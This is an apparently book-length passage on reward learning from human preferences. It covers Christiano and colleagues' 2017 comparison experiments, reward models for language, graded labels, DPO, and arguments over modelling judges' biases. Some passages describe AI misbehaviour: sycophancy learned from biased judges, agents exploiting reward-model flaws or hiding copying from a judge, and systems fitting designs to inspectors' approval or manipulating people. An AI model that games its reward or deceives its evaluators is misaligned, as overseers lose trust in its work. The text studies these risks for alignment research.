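The method trains three reward models and averages their normalised predictions. Each model learns from its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so their predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce. Christiano and colleagues used these differences to choose which pairs of clips to show the judge. The program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, had each model predict the winner of each pair, and selected the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

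"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" selects the pairs on which its reward models disagree most, and calls this a crude approximation. Ideally one would ask the question whose answer would help the agent most, but the models can disagree about a pair that matters little to the policy. On some tasks, choosing pairs at random worked better.

They also held back part of the data to check for overfitting and allowed for a fixed rate of random answers, which a later section examines.

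### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues first used tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared hundreds or thousands of pairs of clips, taking three to five seconds per pair. The benchmarks were a simulated judge that always picked the clip with the higher true reward, and ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

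On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from the simulated judge, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward is easier to learn from because it rewards behaviour that usually leads to success. On most tasks, human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. On one task, with a four-legged robot called Ant, human comparisons were clearly better. The instructions had told the judges to look first at whether the robot was standing upright, which turned out to be a useful intermediate goal.

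The seven Atari games were harder. Judges made 5,500 comparisons per game. On most games, these worked about as well as the same number of simulated comparisons or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the weaker results may be due to judges making mistakes, disagreeing with each other, or labelling in bursts that covered only a narrow part of the game. In Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. Agents trained on simulated comparisons came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, but never reached it on Breakout or Space Invaders.

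In the driving game Enduro, an agent learned better from human judgements than from the true reward. The score rises only when the agent passes other cars, which it rarely does when moving at random. The judges tended to prefer any progress towards passing a car. Measured against the game's score, this was a consistent error, but it gave the agent something to learn from before it first passed a car.

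Human time ranged from 30 minutes to five hours per task, and the judges saw less than 1 per cent of what the agents did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. But they ran each experiment with human judges only once, so differences between tasks may be partly due to luck.

They then taught behaviours for which nobody had a reward function:

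| Behaviour | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A one-legged robot does backflips | 900, in under an hour | It lands upright and repeats the flip consistently |
| A two-legged robot moves forward on one leg | 800, in under an hour | It learns the gait |
| A car in Enduro keeps level with other cars | about 1,300 | It stays level for much of the time, but changes of scenery confuse it |

The evidence for these results consists of videos, and the judges were Christiano and colleagues themselves, who knew exactly what they wanted.

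Further tests used simulated judges and removed one part of the method at a time. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so they played endless rallies. Another test replaced comparisons with the exact total reward of each clip, fitted by regression as in the previous section. Regression did much worse than comparisons on the robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. In the Atari games, where the rewards had been reduced to little more than their sign, neither approach was consistently better.

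### A theory of choice or a ranking loss

Christiano and colleagues introduce the formula by treating the reward as a "latent factor explaining the human's judgments". Taken literally, this means that there is a quantity in the judge's mind, and that the chance of choosing an option rises with it along a logistic curve. Economists have long used the same formula, called the binary logit model, to study how people choose between two options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accordingly describes reward fitting as maximum likelihood estimation of a choice model. On this view, a fitted reward gap of 1 is a measurement of the judge, who would choose the option with the higher reward 73 per cent of the time.

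One can also treat the formula as a convenient loss that pushes preferred behaviour above rejected behaviour. Lambert calls it a "useful approximation of human preferences that often works well". *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise denies that the formula implies human values are literally scalar or logistic, and says the formula is useful because it makes comparisons easy to train on. The 2017 experiments support this view. The simulated judge always picked the better clip, however small the difference, whereas the formula predicts nearly random choices when the difference is small. Most of the agents learned well despite this mismatch.

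Treating the formula as a ranking loss removes the need for the exact logistic curve, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several assumptions that remain. A single number must capture everything that matters about a response, so preferences can't be circular. The comparisons must also be independent of each other and of who judged them. If two groups of judges want different things, the model learns one ranking for both.

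A ranking loss also works only if the better option wins most of its comparisons. The impatient judge in the first section picked the detour only 36 per cent of the time, although they would have preferred it on reflection. Any loss that ranks options by how often they win will put the walk across the rug first, whether or not the curve behind the loss is logistic.

A correct ranking is enough to pick the best of several finished responses. Reinforcement learning needs more than a ranking, because it averages rewards over uncertain outcomes and, in language models, also weighs them against a penalty for changing the model. Both calculations use the sizes of the gaps between rewards, and those sizes come from the logistic curve.

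### Reward models for language

The reward model behind a chatbot is usually a language model itself. Lambert describes the standard recipe. The developer takes a trained language model and adds a small layer that turns its final internal state into one number. The model reads a prompt x with the response that the judge chose, y_c, then the same prompt with the rejected response, y_r. Training minimises

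$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

averaged over all the comparisons. Developers commonly go through the data only once, because the model overfits quickly.

This is the 2017 loss with one score for the whole response instead of a sum over steps. Judges always compare responses to the same prompt, so the arbitrary constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A response that scores 5 is better than one that scores 2 if both answer the same prompt, but scores for responses to different prompts can't be reliably compared.

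Some developers save effort by having judges rank several responses at once. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, judges at OpenAI ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. Pairs from one prompt are closely related, and the reward model overfitted when the developers shuffled them into the data as if they were independent. So the developers kept each prompt's pairs together and averaged their losses, so that a prompt with nine responses counted no more than one with four.

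### "Much better" and "slightly better"

Developers usually reduce graded comparisons to A or B, which discards the grade's information about the size of the gap between them. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways developers have tried to use that information. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the reward difference inside the loss, so that a strong preference required a larger difference. HelpSteer2's developers multiplied the loss by a weight based on the grade. Gunter and colleagues (2024) replaced the definite A-or-B label with a probability.

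| Grade | Margin | Weight | Probability | Gap in reward at which the probability label gives the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Better | 2 | 2 | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Negligibly better | 0 | not used | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The last column is the logarithm of the odds, so it follows from the formula. Only the probability labels set a target for the gap. With a margin or a weight, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, regardless of the grade.

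Afsharrad and colleagues object that someone picked all these numbers by hand, and that none of the three methods rests on an account of how people assign grades. They propose one. The difference in reward, d = r(A) − r(B), is a point on a line, and thresholds ζ cut the line into grades from "A much worse" to "A much better". The probability of a grade no higher than k is

$$P(\text{grade}\le k)=\sigma(\zeta_k-d)$$

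Suppose the thresholds lie at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and the true difference in reward is 1. The judge then says "much better" 27 per cent of the time, "better" 35 per cent, "equal" 20 per cent, "worse" 13 per cent and "much worse" 5 per cent. Training fits the thresholds together with the rewards, so the data determine how large a difference "much better" stands for.

On tests of chat, reasoning and safety, this method matched or outperformed the hand-set ones, and it predicted about 85 per cent of new grades to within one step. It also begins to model the judge, since the thresholds describe how people use the words on the scale. The practical gain from grades remains uncertain. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements as it scaled up.

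### Direct preference optimisation

Once a reward model exists, developers usually train the language model with reinforcement learning to produce responses that score well. They add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the language model as it was before this stage. The policy π maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

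where the second term measures how far its distribution over responses has moved from that of the reference model, and λ sets the price of moving. (Most papers write β for λ, but β already stands for the judge's rationality here.) The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from a known solution to the problem above. The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high reward:

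$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it in practice. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\lambda\log Z(x)$$

The term with Z depends only on the prompt. It is therefore the same for both responses in a comparison, and it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula like any other constant. What remains contains only probabilities that the two language models can compute. Replacing π* with the policy under training, π_θ, gives the DPO loss for a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r:

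$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\log\sigma\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

The training objective is the average of this loss over the comparisons. It has the same form as the reward model's loss, with λ times the logarithm of the change in probability in place of the reward. With λ = 0.1, a reward gap of 1 corresponds to a shift in the odds between the two responses by a factor of about 22,000. Small changes to each word fragment can produce this shift because the fragments' probabilities multiply. If both responses have 200 fragments, raising the probability of each fragment in the chosen response by 2.5 per cent and lowering each in the rejected one by as much is enough.

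Each training step makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the current policy ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting. In their experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning on summaries, dialogue and the tone of film reviews. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning did slightly better in several later comparisons, but many developers still use DPO because it is cheaper and simpler.

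One likely reason for the difference is that basic DPO learns from a fixed set of responses. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, cite a proof that such methods need data covering everything the policy might produce, while reinforcement learning needs data covering only what the best policy would produce. The Pong agents trained on early comparisons had a related problem. Newer versions of DPO generate responses during training and collect new comparisons on them.

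DPO keeps the standard method's interpretation of the judgements. Raheja and Pochhi distinguish two approximations in that method. It converts comparisons into a single score per response, and it relies on a reward model to score responses unlike those in its data. DPO removes the separate reward model but keeps the conversion and its Bradley-Terry formula. If judges consistently favour long answers, for example, DPO directly makes long answers more likely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* makes the same point about judges who disagree, noting that DPO replaces the explicit reward with an implicit one but adds no theory of whose preferences should count.

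## Why some researchers decline to model the judge

Some researchers agree that judges are biased, for example because they consistently favour long answers, but decline to model these biases and correct for them. They doubt that anyone can describe the biases well enough to separate what people want from the mistakes they make, and they expect a wrong description to mislead the learner. Most of their arguments come from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from people's behaviour. The arguments also apply to judgements, because judging is a kind of behaviour.

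### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 paper about comparisons, had posed a deliberately simplified version of the problem in 2015. He assumed a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and a computer with unlimited speed and memory. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what this person wants. Christiano called this the easy goal inference problem because real learners have far less to work with, and he argued that it was still far from solved.

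The table is enough to imitate the person, but a learner that perfectly copies a mediocre chess player will play mediocre chess. The appeal of inferring goals is that a machine could pursue them better than the person does. To do that, it needs an error model, an account of how people fall short of their aims, so that it can decide which of the player's moves to keep and which to discard as mistakes. Christiano therefore considered the error model the main part of the method, though most researchers had modelled errors as random noise.

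Predictive accuracy isn't enough to distinguish a good error model from a bad one, because two models can make the same predictions but imply different things about what the person wants. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning, describe a smoker called Bob who would keep smoking even if a treatment existed that worked for everyone. Bob may value smoking, or he may not value it but be in denial about the health effects or convinced that he would relapse. Both explanations predict that he will smoke in a wide range of real and hypothetical situations. People choose between them using what they know about addiction, which no record of Bob's behaviour contains.

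Christiano also doubted that an adequate error model could be simple. Human decisions result from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, so there may be no good answer to what a "perfect" version of a person would do. He expected describing people's errors to be about as hard as describing their behaviour completely. Simple error models work in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people act almost rationally, but he thought they would probably fail for designing a city or running a company.

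### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a version of this claim. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill and all of their biases. A planner and a reward are compatible with the person's policy π if

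$$p(R)=\pi$$

As in Christiano's problem, the learner already knows π completely, so it learns nothing from watching the person for longer.

Their first theorem states that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward. To prove it, choose the planner that ignores the reward and always returns π. Observation alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. Someone who always walks around the rug to the goal fits all of these descriptions:

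| Planner | Reward | What the person is like |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises return | 10 for the goal, −3 for the rug | Wants to reach the goal and avoid the rug |
| Minimises return | −10 for the goal, 3 for the rug | Wants the opposite and always does the worst possible thing |
| Ignores the reward and takes the detour | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |
| Maximises the immediate reward | 1 for each action the person takes, 0 for any other | Wants to do exactly what they do |
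| Minimises the immediate reward | −1 for each action the person takes, 0 for any other | Dislikes everything they do |

The second description can be built from any sensible account of a person. Define −p as the planner that does with a reward what p would do with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

so every account has a counterpart with the opposite wants that predicts exactly the same behaviour. An agent trained on the counterpart's reward would pace up and down the rug and stay away from the goal.

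Without further assumptions, even a cautious learner can't guarantee a small loss. Suppose it must choose between two options for the person, each worth anything from −1 to 1. At worst, it takes an option worth −1 when the other was worth 1, and loses 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no other rule has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem that generalises this. Whatever policy the learner follows, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose.

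Inverse reinforcement learning has other ambiguities, but they are milder. The arbitrary constant in the reward is usually harmless, and if a person acts optimally, watching them in enough different environments resolves most of the rest. Watching someone of unknown rationality doesn't. In the Bayesian terms of the first section, the learner needs the probability of the behaviour given a reward, which is an average over planners:

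$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_{p}P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p)$$

A learner cannot infer a reward function from human behaviour without P(p), a prior belief about how people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this result to David Hume's argument that one can't derive an "ought" from an "is".

### Why simple explanations don't help

When many explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing in question. Their argument that this fails has three steps:

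1. Given any compatible planner and reward, a short program can compute the person's policy by applying one to the other.
2. Given the policy, another short program can build each of the last three descriptions in the table.
3. Each of those three is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest compatible description, whatever that is.

The second row is about as simple as the first, since it only adds two minus signs. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore isn't a way to distinguish a reward from its opposite. In a talk about the result, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational", which implies that every decision anyone makes is the best they could have made.

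The learner could not pick out the true account of a person's behaviour even if it were as simple as the absurd ones. It might be that simple, since the shortest description of the behaviour might use the person's real wants and biases, just as the shortest description of a planet's path uses the law of gravity. In that case the three steps would still apply, so the absurd accounts would tie with the true one.

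Armstrong and Mindermann expect the true account to be longer, because it contains information that the behaviour doesn't. Unlike their theorem, this is a conjecture. People who have just thought of an irrelevant number let it influence how much they will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to state the size of this error for each product and each person. People also disagree about what counts as an error. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Participants in a study of a famous puzzle about gambles disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right answer has the shortest code, but only if they already knew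 the answer.

Even when the kind of bias is known, behaviour may reveal too little. Much behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, giving disproportionate weight to the near future. They may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, then take the $100 on day 30. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that the behaviour of such people generally does not contain enough information to identify the best policy for them.

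### How a wrong model misleads

The impossibility result leaves open how much harm a slightly wrong model does. Steinhardt and Evans give examples in which a learner is wrong about what a person knows or can do, and so infers the wrong preferences. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, a learner that doesn't account for forgetting will infer that they like resetting them.

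Mistakes about long-term plans are harder to detect. Suppose a person does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model on which they simply enjoy boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model with the right goal that gets two days wrong is less accurate, so a learner that selects for accuracy will choose the first. It will then predict that the person will carry on with the boring work even when a short cut to the goal appears. Steinhardt and Evans concede that a model with the right goal might also predict finer details better, such as how the person works, and so be more accurate overall. But they point out that in language modelling, models built on linguists' theories of sentence structure predicted text less well than models that ignored those theories.

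They also simulated a procrastinator called Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task. The work has a utility of −1 for her, and finishing earns her a reward R, which shrinks slightly each day. A rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all, but Alice waits until the last. One learner modelled her as rational apart from an unknown amount of random noise. After six days it assigned a very high probability to R being less than 1, which would mean that Alice didn't care about the task. When she finally did it, the learner treated her whole record as noise, and its estimate of R returned to roughly its starting value. A second learner, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring.

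The example of Alice is awkward for researchers who decline to model the judge. The learner that failed assumed noisy rationality, and simulations in which the right bias model helps are among the best evidence for modelling the judge. But the second learner succeeded because its designers had included the right bias among its options. Shah and colleagues describe a student who missed a deadline after underestimating the work, and hyperbolic discounting would be the wrong explanation for that. A learner that explains the student's late nights by a strong preference for the present may infer that the student enjoys them, and an assistant acting on this might delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

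### Learning the bias from data

If researchers can't write the biases down, a learner might be able to infer them from data. Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated people, assuming that the way people plan stays constant and that either their behaviour is near-optimal or some of their rewards are known (see the first section).

They used a neural network as the planner, with layers that imitate the steps of a standard planning algorithm. The network takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. It is differentiable, which means that one can calculate how a small change in its weights or inputs would change the policy. The same training procedure can therefore adjust the weights when the rewards are known, or the reward when the weights are fixed, until the network behaves like the person.

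The simulated people moved through 14-by-14 mazes in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One person planned optimally. Two were hyperbolic discounters, only one of whom foresaw their own future temptations. A fourth looked only a few steps ahead, a fifth was too confident that each move would go as intended, and a sixth was not confident enough. Six more planned in the same ways but chose their actions with random noise.

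Shah and colleagues compared two ways of learning the planner, each with 8,000 demonstrations. The first was told the reward in 7,000 of them, learned the planner from these and inferred the reward in the other 1,000. The second knew none of the rewards. It started from a network trained to plan optimally, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. To score a method, they let an optimal planner act on the inferred reward and measured how much of the maximum true reward it collected. Averaging their results over the people with and without random noise gives these percentages:

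| Method | Six people without noise | Six people with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes the person is optimal | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network, assumes noisy rationality | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network, learns the planner from known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network, learns the planner from a near-optimal start | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact algorithm, assumes the person is optimal | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

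With the same network, learning the planner was better on average than assuming one. Shah and colleagues still concluded that the loss from using a network dwarfed this gain, because a network only approximates good planning. They based this on the person who planned optimally. An exact algorithm recovered a reward worth 98.1 per cent of the maximum, against 86.9 and 86.2 per cent for the two learning methods. (Their detailed results give 88.5 per cent for the second method as described here, and 86.2 for a variant.)

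The exact algorithm also did well with biased people who made no random mistakes, even though it assumed that they were optimal. Shah and colleagues suggest that this assumption can work here because the learner can infer where the best square is as long as a person eventually reaches it, and that is nearly all the information it needs in these mazes. When people made random mistakes, the exact algorithm's score halved, and its average over all twelve was well below that of either learning method. The experiment therefore shows that approximation can lower the score by more than learning a bias raises it, but only for people who make no random mistakes.

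Their results also bear out Christiano's point about accuracy. When they left out the near-optimal start, the second method inferred almost worthless rewards, which earned 2.6 per cent of the maximum. They then changed the walls of the mazes and had each method predict what the optimal person would do:

| Method | Share of the maximum reward | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exact algorithm | 98.1% | 25.7% |
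| Network with a near-optimal start | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Network without that start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

Several actions are often equally good, so no method could predict every choice. But a researcher who chose the method that predicted most accurately would have ended up with the worst reward function.

### Judging is often easier than doing

The arguments so far are reasons to distrust models of people. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argue for fitting the reward function directly. Their argument rests on two assumptions.

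Leike and colleagues expect that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough. Most people can work out what others want, although the concepts involved are fuzzy, and machine learning copes well with other fuzzy concepts. For example, nobody can write down which pixels distinguish a cat from a dog, but a network can learn the difference from enough labelled pictures. Leike and colleagues add that some intentions may have no crisp definition, in which case learning them is the only option.

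The second assumption is that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. For example, the judges who taught a simulated robot to do backflips didn't have to control its joints. Leike and colleagues compare this to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One such problem is finding a round trip through a road network that visits every town exactly once. With 20 towns there can be about 60 quadrillion possible routes, but checking a proposed one takes only 20 steps. Most computer scientists believe no fast general method exists for finding such solutions.

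If the second assumption holds, direct fitting can go beyond imitation without an error model. The judge says which outcomes are good, and the agent finds a way to reach them, perhaps one the judge would never have thought of. Judgements can also convey a wish more efficiently than behaviour. Leike and colleagues point out that it's easier to ask for coffee at eight every morning than to make it yourself for several days while a machine watches.

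The assumption that judging work is easier than producing it has exceptions. Judging the answer to a yes-or-no question is as hard as answering it, though Leike and colleagues reply that the judge can ask for an explanation and check that. Christiano, who also favours direct judgement, gives a more difficult case, in which an agent asked for an original picture copies an existing one with small changes. The agent needs to look at only one picture to make the copy, but a judge might have to compare it with every existing picture to detect the copying. He suggests showing the judge how the agent produced its work, or training the agent to point out similarities itself, although an agent trained to get good ratings has little incentive to point them out well.

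Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modelling for work that a person can't evaluate alone. To train an agent to write novels, for example, researchers would first train simpler agents to summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. The judge would then use their reports to rate the novel. Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors would accumulate from one level to the next. They also say the approach's greatest weakness may be that agents can exploit flaws in the reward model. They present the approach as a research programme and its two assumptions as hypotheses.

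### What direct fitting leaves unsolved

The impossibility result is about inferring what people want from what they do. Direct fitting avoids this problem by training a reward model only to reproduce people's judgements. This task has a right answer, and developers can test the model on judgements they have held back, but they have no such test for a theory of what Bob really wants.

But developers train on judgements because they care about what people want, and the result still applies for that purpose. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, direct fitting chooses a planner in advance by assuming that judges prefer whatever they pick, apart from random slips. The same button presses could also come from a judge who wants the opposite, or from one who misread the scene, like the judge in the first section who mistook the rug for floor. Ignoring the first possibility is common sense, but ignoring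 the second means that any mistake judges make consistently becomes part of the reward. For example, a chatbot whose judges like to hear that they are right will learn to agree with them.

Leike and colleagues take people's success at understanding each other as a sign that intentions are learnable. Armstrong and Mindermann say that people succeed because they share assumptions about what is reasonable to want and what counts as a mistake, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observation. A judge who rates an outcome as bad tells the learner something that behaviour alone would not, so labels can supply some of these assumptions, but not those needed to recognise mistakes in the labels themselves.

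Leike and colleagues agree that algorithms should eventually learn how people give feedback, and they cite evidence from MacGlashan and colleagues that this feedback depends on what the agent usually does. But a learner that can't yet interpret feedback can't use feedback to learn how to interpret it. They would start with well-understood forms of feedback, such as comparisons, and build on those. Their disagreement with researchers who model the judge is therefore partly about what to do first.

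Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models*, object to both schools. Their warning also covers ordinary reward models, because they count a learned predictor of human approval as a model of people. Suppose an AI system designs a city's transport network, and people inspect the design before building it. If the system has no model of people, a design that looks good is probably good. But if it has learned what people approve of, the design may look good because the system has fitted it to the inspectors' approval. An accurate model of human psychology would also make it easier for a faulty system to manipulate people, since it indicates which mistakes they make and what they overlook. By that reasoning, a detailed model of the judge's biases is riskier than a plain reward model. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that it's hard to see how to make a system useful without any model of people,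 because human preferences are the main source of information about what useful behaviour is.

### Supplying what the data can't

Armstrong and Mindermann call for explicit normative assumptions, meaning statements about which rewards are plausible and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They hope that a few of these would let a learner infer the rest. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they do share some assumptions. The near-optimal start in the maze experiment is an assumption of this kind. It ruled out the hypothesis that the person always does the worst possible thing, and it raised the second method's average score from 2.6 to 86.4 per cent.

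A researcher who knows what someone is trying to achieve, as in a game with a fixed score, can also learn how that person plans from any consistent shortfall. Shah and colleagues' first method did this and had the best average of all. However, it was given the reward for seven of every eight demonstrations, and each simulated person had the same bias in every maze. Shah and colleagues call this consistency a strong assumption, because real people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. For example, someone who plans badly in a maze may plan a journey well.

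A third proposal is to improve the judgements instead of modelling their flaws. Steinhardt and Evans note a common view that decisions come closer to people's real values when they take more time, consult experts or try out the options first. A learner could then aim to predict what a person would choose after reflection. Christiano built a design for an agent on this idea, which he calls approval-directed. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* gives the rule as choosing the action a that maximises

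$$V(a)=\text{how good the operator would consider } a \text{, upon reflection}$$

Like a TAMER agent, an approval-directed agent does not add up future signals. Christiano expects such an agent to cope better with mistakes than one that pursues a goal. If the judge is bored and rates carelessly, the agent behaves carelessly, but it doesn't work towards a distorted goal or try to hide the problem. It also has less reason to deceive the judge. An agent that maximises future ratings may gain from a trick that works, but an approval-directed agent evaluates the trick by what the judge would think of it now.

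With this formula, the difficult part becomes defining "upon reflection" exactly. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), a sympathetic reassessment of Christiano's idea, raises two further problems. An agent considers far more plans than a person could rate, so it needs a learned substitute for the judge, whose ratings may differ from the judge's. The agent is also limited by what the judge understands. If asked to invent a new technology, it may propose a plan that relies on physics the judge has never heard of, and neither the judge nor a faithful substitute could evaluate that plan.

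## Why others model the judge

A judge's biases remain in the data even if the learner doesn't model them. A learner that uses the Bradley-Terry formula already treats judges as noisily rational, and where they aren't, it can go as wrong as it would with a mistaken model of procrastination. Some researchers therefore argue that even a rough account of how people go wrong is better than the standard formula. Their clearest evidence comes from simulations of people performing tasks, since models of how people judge are newer and harder to test.

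### Biases as changes to the Bellman equation

Chan and colleagues measured how much worse a learner performs when it models a biased person incorrectly. They simulated the people because an experimenter can't give a real person one chosen bias and has no independent record of what that person wants. Asking people what they want wouldn't provide such a record, because their answers may be biased too.

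Their biases are the altered Bellman equations from the first section. The unaltered equation, which a rational planner solves, is

$$V(s)=\max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

Here P is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. Chan and colleagues studied eight departures from rationality, one of which was noisy rationality itself. The table spells out three of the others:

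| Bias | Change to the equation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control | Raise each probability to the power n, then rescale so that they add up to 1 | With n = 2, a move that works 80 per cent of the time seems to work 94 per cent of the time |
| Loss aversion | Replace a gain r with log(1 + r), and a loss of size r with −c log(1 + r) | With c = 2, losing 10 weighs twice as much as gaining 10 |
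| Short-sightedness | Apply the equation only h times | Anything more than h steps away counts for nothing |

The simulated people acted in 20 randomly generated problems, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states could carry a reward, each with four possible values, which makes 64 candidate reward functions. After watching up to 30 steps, the learner used Bayes' rule to calculate the exact probability of every candidate. This avoided the accuracy loss that Shah and colleagues had from approximating with neural networks.

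The learner's score was its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward. Lower is better. A learner that ignores the behaviour and treats all 64 candidates as equally likely scores 4.16.

### The cost of assuming noisy rationality

When the learner modelled biased people as noisily rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. This can happen because log loss penalises a confident mistake more than an uncertain prediction. For example, if the learner gives the true reward a probability of one in a thousand, its log loss is 6.9.

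Chan and colleagues illustrate the mistake with a small grid that has a nearby reward and a distant one. A person who looks only four steps ahead walks to the nearby reward because the distant one is too far away for them to consider. A learner that assumes the person is noisily rational concludes that the nearby reward is not much smaller than the distant one, since otherwise the person would not have gone there. Watching the person for longer makes the learner more certain of this conclusion.

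The learner didn't need a perfect model of people's biases to do better than it did by assuming noisy rationality. In many cases it did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. Some simulated people were short-sighted because they had a low discount factor, while others gave full weight to everything within a fixed number of steps and none to anything beyond. Mistaking either kind of short-sightedness for the other still gave better results than assuming noisy rationality.

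### What a short-sighted driver reveals

With the right model, the learner could also learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. This was true at some strength of bias for seven of the eight departures from rationality, all except loss aversion.

A simulated driver shows why. The driver has to merge into traffic, and the learner wants to know how much they care about speed. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges between two other cars whatever the answer, so the manoeuvre reveals nothing. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed swerves off the road to overtake the car in front, because they don't look far enough ahead to see why this is a bad idea. One who cares less merges like everyone else. Chan and colleagues tested four possible rewards, so complete ignorance corresponds to a log loss of 1.386:

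| Steps the driver looks ahead | Log loss | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 |

The most short-sighted driver revealed about as much as a yes-or-no answer that rules out half the possibilities, while the most far-sighted driver revealed almost nothing.

The learner benefits only because it correctly models the driver as short-sighted. If it modelled them as a careful planner, it would have to attribute the swerve to an extreme preference for speed or a preference for driving off the road. Chan and colleagues say exploiting a bias takes a precise model, although a rough one is enough to do better than a model that assumes noisy rationality. They also suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, but they did not test this with real people.

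### How accurate the model must be

Better models of people would be of little use if a tiny error in the model could ruin the inferred reward, because no model will ever be exact. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging and one encouraging result about the effect of such errors. They measure the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The penalty that keeps a language model close to its reference model uses the same measure.

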